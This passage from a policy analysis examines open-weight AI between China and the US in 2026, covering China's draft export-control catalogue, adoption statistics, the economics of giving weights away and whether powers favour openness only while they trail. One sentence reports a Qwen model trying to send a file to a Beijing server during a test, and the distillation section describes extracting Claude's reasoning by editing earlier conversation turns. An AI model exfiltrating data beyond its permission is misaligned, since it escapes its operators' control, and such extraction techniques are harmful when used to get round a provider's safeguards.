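Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) also notes. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, exceeds it too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong includes it in the top ten.

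These thresholds measure size and rank, neither of which tracks danger well. A small model may be better at hacking than a large one. Under the top-ten rule, a model could also become unrestricted without changing at all, once enough rivals had overtaken it. The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities address danger directly, but they are hard to apply to a general model. Any strong programming model can find some vulnerabilities, so the ministries would have to decide at what point this ability makes the whole model a restricted or prohibited technology.

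#### Would a new open release need approval?

Under China's draft revision of its export-control catalogue, a company would need approval to open-source a model above one of the thresholds, though the approval would be close to a formality. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would be outside the controls. Making AI technology open-source would count as an export but would qualify for automatic licensing, so a company could in most cases export as soon as it had filed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) interprets the draft the same way.

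The new rules therefore do not cover the published weights of Kimi K3, but a successor of the same size would need a filing. A model below all the thresholds and trained on no protected data would generally need no filing or licence. A company presumably could not release a model trained on core data, because it cannot get a licence for a prohibited export.

Under the Biden administration's rule on weights, a developer could take a model out of the controls by publishing it, whereas the Chinese draft exempts weights that are already public but treats the first publication as an export. Beijing would therefore learn of a large release before it happened and have a procedure for refusing it. Automatic licences make a refusal unlikely for now. But the ministry says it will keep adjusting the catalogue, and ending automatic licensing for one kind of model would be a much smaller step than creating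 a new licence.

The spokesperson's answers also cover other ways a Chinese company could take a model abroad. The draft would work roughly as follows for a model in the restricted category.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, website, app or subscription software | No export licence |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | No export licence |
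| Runs the model abroad on its own cloud | Automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Installs an unpublished model on other servers abroad | Licence required |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson also promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, when they work together on training, shared technology or common rules.

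#### Registration in the meantime

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology. The requirement also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner's control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list.

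In the announcement, the ministry asks companies to register and doesn't mention permission. The registration form has fields for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These suit a contract with one customer, but someone who publishes weights has no particular recipient, makes them available in every country and usually charges nothing. The ministry therefore seems to have had ordinary technology deals in mind. Developers of open models have used the procedure anyway, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, which did so within a week.

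Yuyuan Tantian, which reported the two registrations, had reason to reassure people, because it was answering a rumour that China was stopping AI exports. It also reported that the ministries began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said that the ministries kept changing the technical limits as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' requests. This may be why foreigners could still use Chinese models freely in October, although officials had reportedly talked in July of restricting their access.

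The public could comment on the draft until November 15. The ministries can still change its thresholds or its lenient treatment of open source in the final catalogue.

#### What the draft protects

Washington's order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using two American models on Anthropic's own servers. Under the Chinese draft, Beijing would control transfers of the technology itself, but a foreigner could use the strongest Chinese model through a website without anyone needing an export licence.

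The line the draft draws makes more sense as protection of Chinese technology than as a defense against hackers, who can also do harm through an API, although the provider can at least watch for it and close the account. Rong describes the policy as putting "technological sovereignty" first and connects it with Manus, an AI agent startup that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks, the government prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. With the catalogue, companies like Manus would know in advance which technologies they may not take abroad.

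The ministry also cites safety. It says that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI-generated malware to attack critical infrastructure, endangering both China and everyone else, and that it wants AI to stay under human control. There is no reason to doubt its sincerity. But an automatic licence for open releases does nothing to keep a dangerous model from such people unless the ministry puts the model in the prohibited category. The draft's text alone can't show whether it is the beginning of a turn away from open weights.

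### Other ways to stop a release

Beijing would have ways to stop a release even without the catalogue. Developers register their AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, which gives the regulator leverage over any developer with customers in China. The registration requirement does not cover files on a foreign website, but few Chinese companies would risk their home market over one release.

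Ethics rules apply earlier, during development. On April 3, 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Until then, institutions had handled most reviews themselves. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that, under the measures, the authorities organise an expert review for research on models that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and on highly autonomous decision-making systems. Projects that already have regulatory approval in the relevant area can skip this review. Many chatbots could plausibly fall into the first category, so an expert panel could object to a model long before its developer had any weights to publish. However, the measures also direct agencies to support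 the open-sourcing of high-quality data.

China's statutes contain less about open weights. A new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to promoting AI innovation and tightening oversight of AI's ethics and risks. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that the article creates no detailed duties for companies but gives later regulations a basis in statute. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft of a general AI law.

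A law of that kind could specify who decides on a release and on what grounds. Chinese developers can now tell roughly which models are large enough to need a filing, but not how dangerous a model would have to be for the state to refuse the filing. Officials may not need a formal refusal. Webster writes that the government could stop a company from publishing "through legal or other means", and the July meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai suggest how the other means might work. Officials could talk to a few companies in private, and the public might never learn that a model was held back.

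## What does each power gain by giving weights away?

A developer earns nothing when someone downloads its open-weight model. Any gain to the company or its country comes later, from what people build on the model, the machines they run it on and the paid products they stop buying. These gains depend on people using the model, and by most counts they now use Chinese open models more than American ones.

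### Counting adoption

Most counts use data from Hugging Face, where developers post and download open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. American models led in total downloads until late July 2025. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, and American models had 723 million. The report also counted derivatives, the modified versions that other people make and upload. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

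In this count a download is any request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same small model for every automated test adds as much as a crowd of new users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records to remove such traffic. They counted at most one download per user per day, ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads and looked at models of every kind from the previous year. Between August 2024 and August 2025, models from Chinese developers received 17.1% of these downloads and models from American developers 15.8%. More than half were of models published by unaffiliated users and international online groups, many of whom repackage companies' models.

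That is a much smaller Chinese lead, but timing may explain much of the difference. Lambert and Brand also found the two countries nearly level in August 2025, 23 million downloads apart. The cleaner data end just as the Chinese lead began to grow.

Several later counts used less careful methods. Two come from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as relayed by Constellation Research and by Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*. Ma (2026) reports a third, by a South Korean think tank, in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. It covers 1,845 models published by South Korean accounts.

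| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Six months to August 2026 | Qwen: 3 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million | Zhang |
| Derivatives | Total by summer 2026 | Qwen: 151,448 | Google: 82,506; Meta: about 58,000 | Constellation Research |
| Origin of the models that South Koreans built on | January to August 2026 | 49.3% | 35.9% | Ma |

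Zhang and Ma write for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but neither set of figures comes from a Chinese source. The Korean result is the most striking, because South Korea is an American ally with a national programme to build its own models. In 2023 only 1.2% of new South Korean models were derived from Chinese models.

The exact totals are less reliable than the trend. Alibaba's Qwen team claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's summer figure. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

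Another measure is how much text people process with each model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, publishes these figures. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Longpre and colleagues distrust this source because OpenRouter's users are not typical and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. The figures also leave out customers who buy directly from a developer, such as a bank that buys Claude from Anthropic.

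American open models can still find users. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Six months after release, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below its benchmark throughout. The Chinese lead therefore seems to come more from the number of good Chinese releases than from reluctance to use American ones.

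### What the counts leave out

Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"*. People use the small models for jobs like search and document tagging. Kimi K3 hardly affects the download totals, and if a company downloads it once to serve a million customers, that counts as one download.

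Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that downloads matter but acknowledges that they are not the same as revenue or deployment. In Mozilla's survey of professional developers, open models made it into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap more to poor tooling than to weak models.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that researchers at American companies often use Chinese models in their papers, but that US patents almost never mention one. They suspect that companies leave them out for legal and political reasons, in which case patents understate the use. None of these counts measures how many ministries or hospitals would struggle without Qwen, which a government seeking influence would most want to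 know.

### Switching costs and standards

A company that builds on an open model often fine-tunes the weights on its own data, writes software around them and tests the result. Harvey, for example, spent two months working on Kimi K3. A company that switches to another model has to repeat much of this work, which gives it a reason to stay with the first.

But fine-tuning changes one particular set of weights, so when Moonshot publishes a new Kimi, Harvey has to fine-tune again whether it picks the new Kimi or a Qwen model. Some of the surrounding software will carry over more easily to another Kimi model, but that is a weaker reason to stay with Kimi.

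Developers leave quickly. Among the leading open models on OpenRouter, Meta's share of the text processed fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, after the disappointing Llama 4. European models, mostly from the French company Mistral, fell from 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 to 4% two years later. But some users stay, since about a tenth of new derivatives were still based on Llama in early 2026.

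Standards could last longer than any one model. Each model family has its own conventions for formatting conversations and calling outside tools. Toolmakers support the most popular family first, which makes it easier to use and so more popular still. Other developers may then copy its conventions so their models work with the same tools.

The White House had a similar idea when it wrote of open models becoming global standards. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese policy documents also connect open AI with technical standards and compatible interfaces. Just Security predicts that the country whose models become the building blocks will have "enduring influence over security, standards, interoperability, and trust", but gives no example of a standard that China has set this way.

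There is better evidence that American engineers now work with Chinese designs. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the Hugging Face summer report. Many of these adaptations only compressed a model or prepared it to run on particular chips, so they show familiarity with Chinese models more than dependence on them.

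### Business for clouds and chipmakers

Alibaba makes the Qwen models and also sells cloud computing. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's open releases as a strategy for building an ecosystem and infrastructure. A developer might start with a small Qwen model on a laptop, find customers, and need servers. Alibaba can rent out those servers and run a larger Qwen model on them. But the developer can also run the same weights on an American cloud, in which case Alibaba earns nothing.

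Chipmakers have a safer position, because every copy of a model needs hardware to run on. The American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each posted more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. Hugging Face thinks these releases, which are optimised for the two companies' hardware, serve partly to show it off. Who trained a model matters little to Nvidia. Brookings notes that Nvidia had compressed the version of GLM-5.2 that helped Hugging Face investigate its July break-in.

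The United States therefore gains from Chinese open models too, as long as most of the world runs them on American chips. China would like to change this. Chinese developers now release models with explicit support for Chinese chips, and Alibaba has invested in chips for running open models. If a popular model ran best on Chinese chips, foreign buyers would have a reason to consider them. However, Hugging Face reported in March that most models were still optimised for Nvidia chips.

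### Undercutting a rival's paid models

Closed developers have to recover the cost of training through their prices. Once a model's weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it without paying to train it. Competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. Closed developers must then charge less or lose customers, which leaves them less money for their next model. If most closed developers are American, a Chinese release can slow American AI even if it earns China nothing.

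Open models are cheaper than closed ones. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), GLM-5.2, which lists at $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, which lists at $50, in a web page design test. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. List prices can be misleading because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same job. The price gap is also smaller for the strongest open models. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index and cost 60% as much.

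龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, cites a June 2026 report by the bank UBS that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. Many route simple tasks to cheap models, some of them Chinese, and keep expensive ones for hard tasks. On the web platform Vercel, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests that month.

This leaves closed developers with only the profitable end of the market. Fable 5 still clearly led Kimi K3 in tests of professional knowledge work, where customers may care more about quality than price. Low prices may not last. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase by an open developer that Mozilla recorded. Other hosts can offer DeepSeek's published models for less, which limits how much it can raise prices.

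### Political defaults

A model's training affects what it says about Taiwan or Tiananmen, and developers who build on it may never check those answers. An AI tutor built on a Chinese model could therefore teach pupils in another country Beijing's account of history without anyone having decided that it should. The White House's Action Plan applies the same idea to American models.

For this to help a government, the model's defaults have to suit that government, developers have to leave them in, and users have to believe the answers. Kimi doesn't meet the first condition, since it did as well as Claude and GPT in the censorship tests that Govrin cites. Developers who object to the defaults can fine-tune them away. Test scores don't measure whether anyone abroad changes their mind after using a model, so this gain is the most speculative. Most business uses, such as writing code, don't involve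 these subjects.

### Goodwill from states that want their own AI

Many governments want AI that a foreign power cannot turn off. An open model meets that need, and they can also adapt it to local languages and keep their data under national law. Xinhua presents Chinese releases as a way to close an "intelligence gap" for poorer countries.

The American order against Anthropic in June helped this argument. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a workshop held days after the order, reports that the foreign reaction was mainly fear of an American "kill switch", not concern about what the model could do. The memo predicts that countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some capacity of their own, possibly including modified foreign open models, in case that access fails.

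China gains goodwill by supplying many of those models, but these governments choose open weights so that they will not depend on the supplier, and they may still vote against Beijing at the United Nations. The United States instead offers assured access to its best closed models in return for security commitments. Stanford FSI thinks this could appeal to states that need the most capable models for a few purposes, but doubts that they trust Washington to keep its word.

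### Letting others supply the chips

US limits on chip exports give China a further reason to publish weights. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 limits.

The chip shortage makes it hard for a developer to serve many users while training its next model. Webster points out that publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of those users. Hosts in other countries can even use chips that the developer could not buy. The developer loses the fees those hosts collect, but its model reaches far more people than its own servers could support.

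The mechanism makes sense, but it is harder to show that it caused China's turn to open weights. Jin and colleagues studied forks, the copies programmers make of a code repository to work on it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of Chinese language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository, or about one extra copy for every seven repositories, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around the chip controls. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and it concerns programmers copying code, not companies deciding whether to publish weights.

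The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development*, which reports on a Stanford analysis, links the chip limits to Chinese developers' focus on efficient models. But a developer short of chips would want an efficient model whether or not it published the weights.

The timing suggests that Chinese companies were also imitating DeepSeek. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, posted nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models in 2025. Baidu and MiniMax had preferred closed models until DeepSeek's success in January 2025, more than two years after the chip controls began. The chip shortage may explain why openness suited so many Chinese companies, but they may have switched when they did because DeepSeek had succeeded.

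#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also get around the shortage by renting advanced chips in data centres outside China. On November 19, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a rule into effect to prevent companies from using this kind of remote computing to circumvent existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to or for companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than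 a large AI company uses. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting chips across sites.

Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, because BIS fears that chips sent there will end up in China. The rule formally rescinds most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

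The rule could make publishing weights more attractive. If Moonshot rents a large data centre in Malaysia to serve Kimi K3 to foreigners, the centre's chip supplier now needs a licence. If an American host downloads the weights and sells access to its own customers, it does not seem to be providing computing "to or for" Moonshot, though it might be if it ran the model on Moonshot's behalf under a contract.

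But the rule also makes it harder for Chinese developers to train models on rented chips, so they may have fewer strong models to publish. The rule is too recent for anyone to know which effect will be larger.

### Does adoption bring power?

A government that wants to pressure another needs something it can withhold. Washington could withhold Fable 5 in June, but Beijing cannot take Qwen back from its users. Even if China banned all AI exports, Singapore could keep running and improving its Qwen-based national model. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size, although the advantage shrank as the models grew larger.

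A good reply to this is that old weights lose their value. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and developers that stop updating their models soon lose users to those that don't. A country that relies on Qwen will want the next version, which Alibaba could keep closed or the Chinese government could forbid it to release.

Influence can also come from the software and services around an open product. Brookings stresses the value of the harness, the software that turns a model into a tool for a particular job, and cites Linux and Android as open systems that became the basis of profitable businesses. Android also shows how a publisher's country can gain leverage over users. Its code is open, but when the United States restricted Huawei, the Chinese company lost access to parts of the Android ecosystem. The restriction hurt Huawei but also gave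 it a reason to stop depending on Android, and it then developed its own open operating system, OpenHarmony.

The reply works only if users cannot get a comparable successor elsewhere. Llama's users found one in Qwen and DeepSeek within months, so a single company has little leverage over them. A government that can stop all its developers at once has more. If Beijing held back every new Chinese model, users of open weights would lose most of their best options for a time. They would probably turn to American models, as the quick success of GPT-OSS suggests, and Beijing would lose its lead by withholding its own.

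Both powers therefore have to keep releasing models to retain what they have gained. If either paused for six months, the models people had already downloaded would still work, but many new projects would start from the other power's models.

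## Does a power favour openness only while it trails?

A developer gives up more by publishing weights when its model is better than its competitors'. A company with the best model can charge for something nobody else sells, and it loses that advantage once other companies can host the model too. A company whose model is six months behind has little to lose, because customers can already buy something better. According to the trailing-power hypothesis, this is why developers and states favour open weights while they trail, and they will stop once they lead.

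### What the hypothesis predicts

If developers and governments favour openness only while they trail, no developer would publish the best model in existence. A developer with several models would publish those that rivals have already matched and keep the others closed. It would become less open as it caught up with the leader, and more open again if it fell back. A government whose developers lead would be warier of releases than one whose developers trail, and the two governments would swap attitudes when the lead changed hands.

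A leader that published its best model would refute the hypothesis. A trailing company that kept its models closed would be consistent with it, because having little to lose is not in itself a reason to release a model. But if many trailing companies stay closed, something other than rank must determine whether companies release their models.

### Who trails, and by how much

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has used it to compare countries. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open models with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index by Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and counted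 the days since that model came out. Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person needs to do them.

| Trailing models | Leading models | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese | Best American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight | Best closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
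| Best open-weight | Best closed | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model | Closed models | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model | Closed models | December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The gap between American and Chinese models is largely the same as the gap between closed and open ones, because the strongest closed models are American and most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index in October 2026, with one model from Google and another from Anthropic tied behind them.

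All these figures are rough. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Scores also rise in jumps with each release, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that an analyst can count from the leading model that scored just above, which gives too short a lag, count from the one just below, which gives too long a lag, or fit smooth curves to both groups. Raschka counts from the model above, and notes that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

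The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from different years by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was made. In May, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimated a longer lag for Chinese models, of about eight months. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* pointed out that only the US government can run some of CAISI's tests. Those tests could reveal that a developer had tuned its model to the public ones, but outsiders can't check them. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. That is consistent with a lag of several months, because a small difference in score can take months to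 make up.

China therefore trails in general ability by two to eight months, depending on how and when it is measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open models six to seven months behind in hacking. The general gap isn't clearly closing. Epoch estimated that open models lagged closed ones by three months in October 2025 and by four in May 2026. Among open models alone, the best American one is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

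### Meta changed course twice

Meta published its Llama models while it trailed the closed leaders, though the gap was sometimes small. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, by Raschka's measure. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta was well behind by then, as Llama 4 had disappointed users that spring. But Zuckerberg was writing about the superintelligent AI that Meta hoped to build, so he may have been planning for the position he expected Meta to hold in the future.

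In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first frontier model and its first without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. It scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model then available. Fortune (2026) reported that by July Muse Spark's successor trailed the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard.

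Meta then returned to open weights. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). It also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune called Meta's most advanced model on the market. In October it released Muse Spark Open, which Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the most capable American open-weight model so far (AFP, *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*, 2026). As the hypothesis predicts, Meta released open weights while it was behind, kept its weights closed when it had nearly caught up, and opened them again a few months later.

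Meta gave a different reason for closing Muse Spark. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, reports that the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards, and that Wang considered the model unsuitable for open release "in its current form". Meta may have found better safeguards by October. But Chinese developers had also published stronger open models by then, which weakened both the safety and the commercial reasons for withholding Muse Spark, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. DeepSeek's release levels also mix these motives, because the levels depend on what other developers have already published.

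Zuckerberg defended Meta's return to openness on principle in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published with Muse Glimmer. He argued that advanced AI is safest when everyone has it, since people and institutions then keep one another in check. Courts, he wrote, would become less fair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. The same argument applied in April, when Meta kept its best model closed. Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that the essay was partly a recruiting pitch (Heath).

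### OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral

OpenAI published the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and released the closed GPT-5 two days later. They score 140.8 and 150.0 on Epoch's index. In July, Alibaba had published an open Qwen model that scores 145.8, so customers could already get a stronger model than gpt-oss-120b for free. This fits the prediction about which models stay closed. It also shows that a leading company can sincerely support open weights without risking its lead.

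Alibaba is a harder case. In September 2025 it offered Qwen3-Max only through an API, although the model scored 144.9, slightly below Alibaba's open model from July. In August 2026 it announced that it would publish Qwen3.8-Max, then its strongest model (Zhang, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, 2026). On November 16 it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights but promised to release smaller versions (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026).

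Qwen4-Max's coding scores give only mixed support to the idea that Alibaba closed its best model as it caught up. Alibaba claimed that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that it narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, 75.7 to 74.2, but scored 48.5 on another, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro by then, so on that test, at least, Alibaba had no lead to protect even over a free Chinese model.

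Money is a likelier reason. In August Alibaba was reportedly planning to ask large commercial users of its next open model for a share of their revenue (TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026)). Keeping the weights closed is a simpler way to bring in revenue, because no other host can sell the model. Safety may also have played a part. Alibaba says it removed training data that would have improved the model's attack skills. The Canadian AI company Cohere had reported in October that an open Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

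Mistral, best known for open models, also kept a model closed while far behind, offering Mistral Medium 3 only through an API in May 2025. Epoch AI scored it at 134.9, about 12 points below OpenAI's o3, which had come out three weeks earlier. Being behind therefore doesn't make a company publish its weights. The narrower claim that leaders don't publish their best models has held up better. Every open model for which Raschka gives a figure was at least two months behind when its weights came out.

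### Do governments follow the same pattern?

Washington has encouraged open weights since July 2025, even though the United States leads in AI overall. This contradicts the simplest form of the hypothesis, that a power favours openness only while it trails. The hypothesis fits better if it refers to the race between open models. NTIA raised its concern about foreign armies in 2024, when American open models led. The Action Plan's passage on open models, written after DeepSeek's success, omits that concern.

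Testing the idea by choosing which race counts after seeing the result is risky, though. The presidency also changed hands between the two documents, and the new administration disliked most kinds of regulation. The law on what developers could publish hardly changed. The American record supports the modest conclusion that a government becomes keener on open models when its country's open models are losing users, as long as its companies' best models stay closed.

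China provides less evidence because its developers have never led. If it favours openness only while it trails, its controls should tighten as its models approach the frontier, and there are signs of this. Officials discussed new controls in July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 topped a leaderboard, and the October draft would control any model ranked in the world's top ten.

The draft fits this pattern only loosely, though. It licenses first releases automatically, so it does not yet make Chinese developers less open, and it could equally be a response to hacking or to the loss of companies like Manus.

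### Rival explanations

Four other explanations account for some of the same facts. They differ from the hypothesis in what they predict when a developer's rank changes or stays the same.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | Companies that sell access stay closed even when behind. Companies that sell chips or advertising publish even when ahead. | Mistral and Alibaba closed some models while behind. Meta closed Muse Spark although its business had not changed. |
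| Chip scarcity | Developers that lack chips publish, and those with plenty have less reason to. | Meta published with good access to chips. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max while chips in China were still scarce. |
| Research culture | A company's policy stays the same as its rank changes. | DeepSeek and Moonshot kept publishing. Meta and Alibaba switched back and forth. |
| State preference | Companies in one country move together. | Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max within two weeks of each other. |

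None of these explanations fits every case. Business model best explains the releases from Alibaba and Mistral, and rank best explains Meta's. It is too early to tell for DeepSeek, because until a company takes the lead, publishing out of conviction looks the same as publishing because it trails. State preference seems to explain individual releases least well, although Beijing must at least tolerate them.

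Nvidia, which profits from open models through its chip sales, could provide a cleaner test of the hypothesis. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection, the American startup behind Beam, according to Zhou. If Nvidia or Reflection built the best model in the world, the hypothesis predicts that they would keep it closed, even though Nvidia would have a commercial reason to publish it. It would be an even more informative test if a Chinese developer took the lead, especially DeepSeek, whose policy allows it to publish such a model if the remaining risk is low enough.

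### Distillation

A trailing developer can use distillation to train its model on a stronger model's answers, a source of training material that the leader lacks. Distillation works best when the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, since the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result. A follower spends much less on finding out how to reach a given level of capability, and so loses less by releasing its model openly.

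A developer that takes the lead no longer has a stronger model to copy, and its own answers become the ones worth copying. It can watch for bulk copying through its own API, but not when rivals run the model on their own machines, so taking the lead would give it another reason to keep its weights closed.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distilling its models earlier in 2026, and the Trump administration promised to crack down on Chinese companies that did this to American ones, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). In October Anthropic described attempts on an industrial scale. Zhou summarises its countermeasures:

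- It stopped users from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped them to extract Claude's reasoning.
- It introduced a system to detect bulk extraction, with a reported false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- It cut the quotas of suspected distillers and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful.

Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and conceded that its defences against distillation cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers. It urged other American providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers would otherwise move to the service with the weakest ones.

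The dispute over distillation also divides American companies. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, while Meta took the other side. Zuckerberg wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and argued that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself like this. Heath reports that Zuckerberg added this defence to the essay late. The companies with the strongest models want to forbid distillation, while one that is trying to catch up wants to keep it, so a company's position on distillation seems to depend on its rank at least as much as its position on openness does.

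It is hard to say how much of China's progress came from distillation. Even if the allegations are accurate, they show only that people extracted a great deal of Claude's output, not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. If distillation mattered a lot and Anthropic's defences work, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release in November than Kimi K3 had been in July, but Moonshot probably did much of the training before the new defences were in place.

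### What a change of leader would do to an agreement

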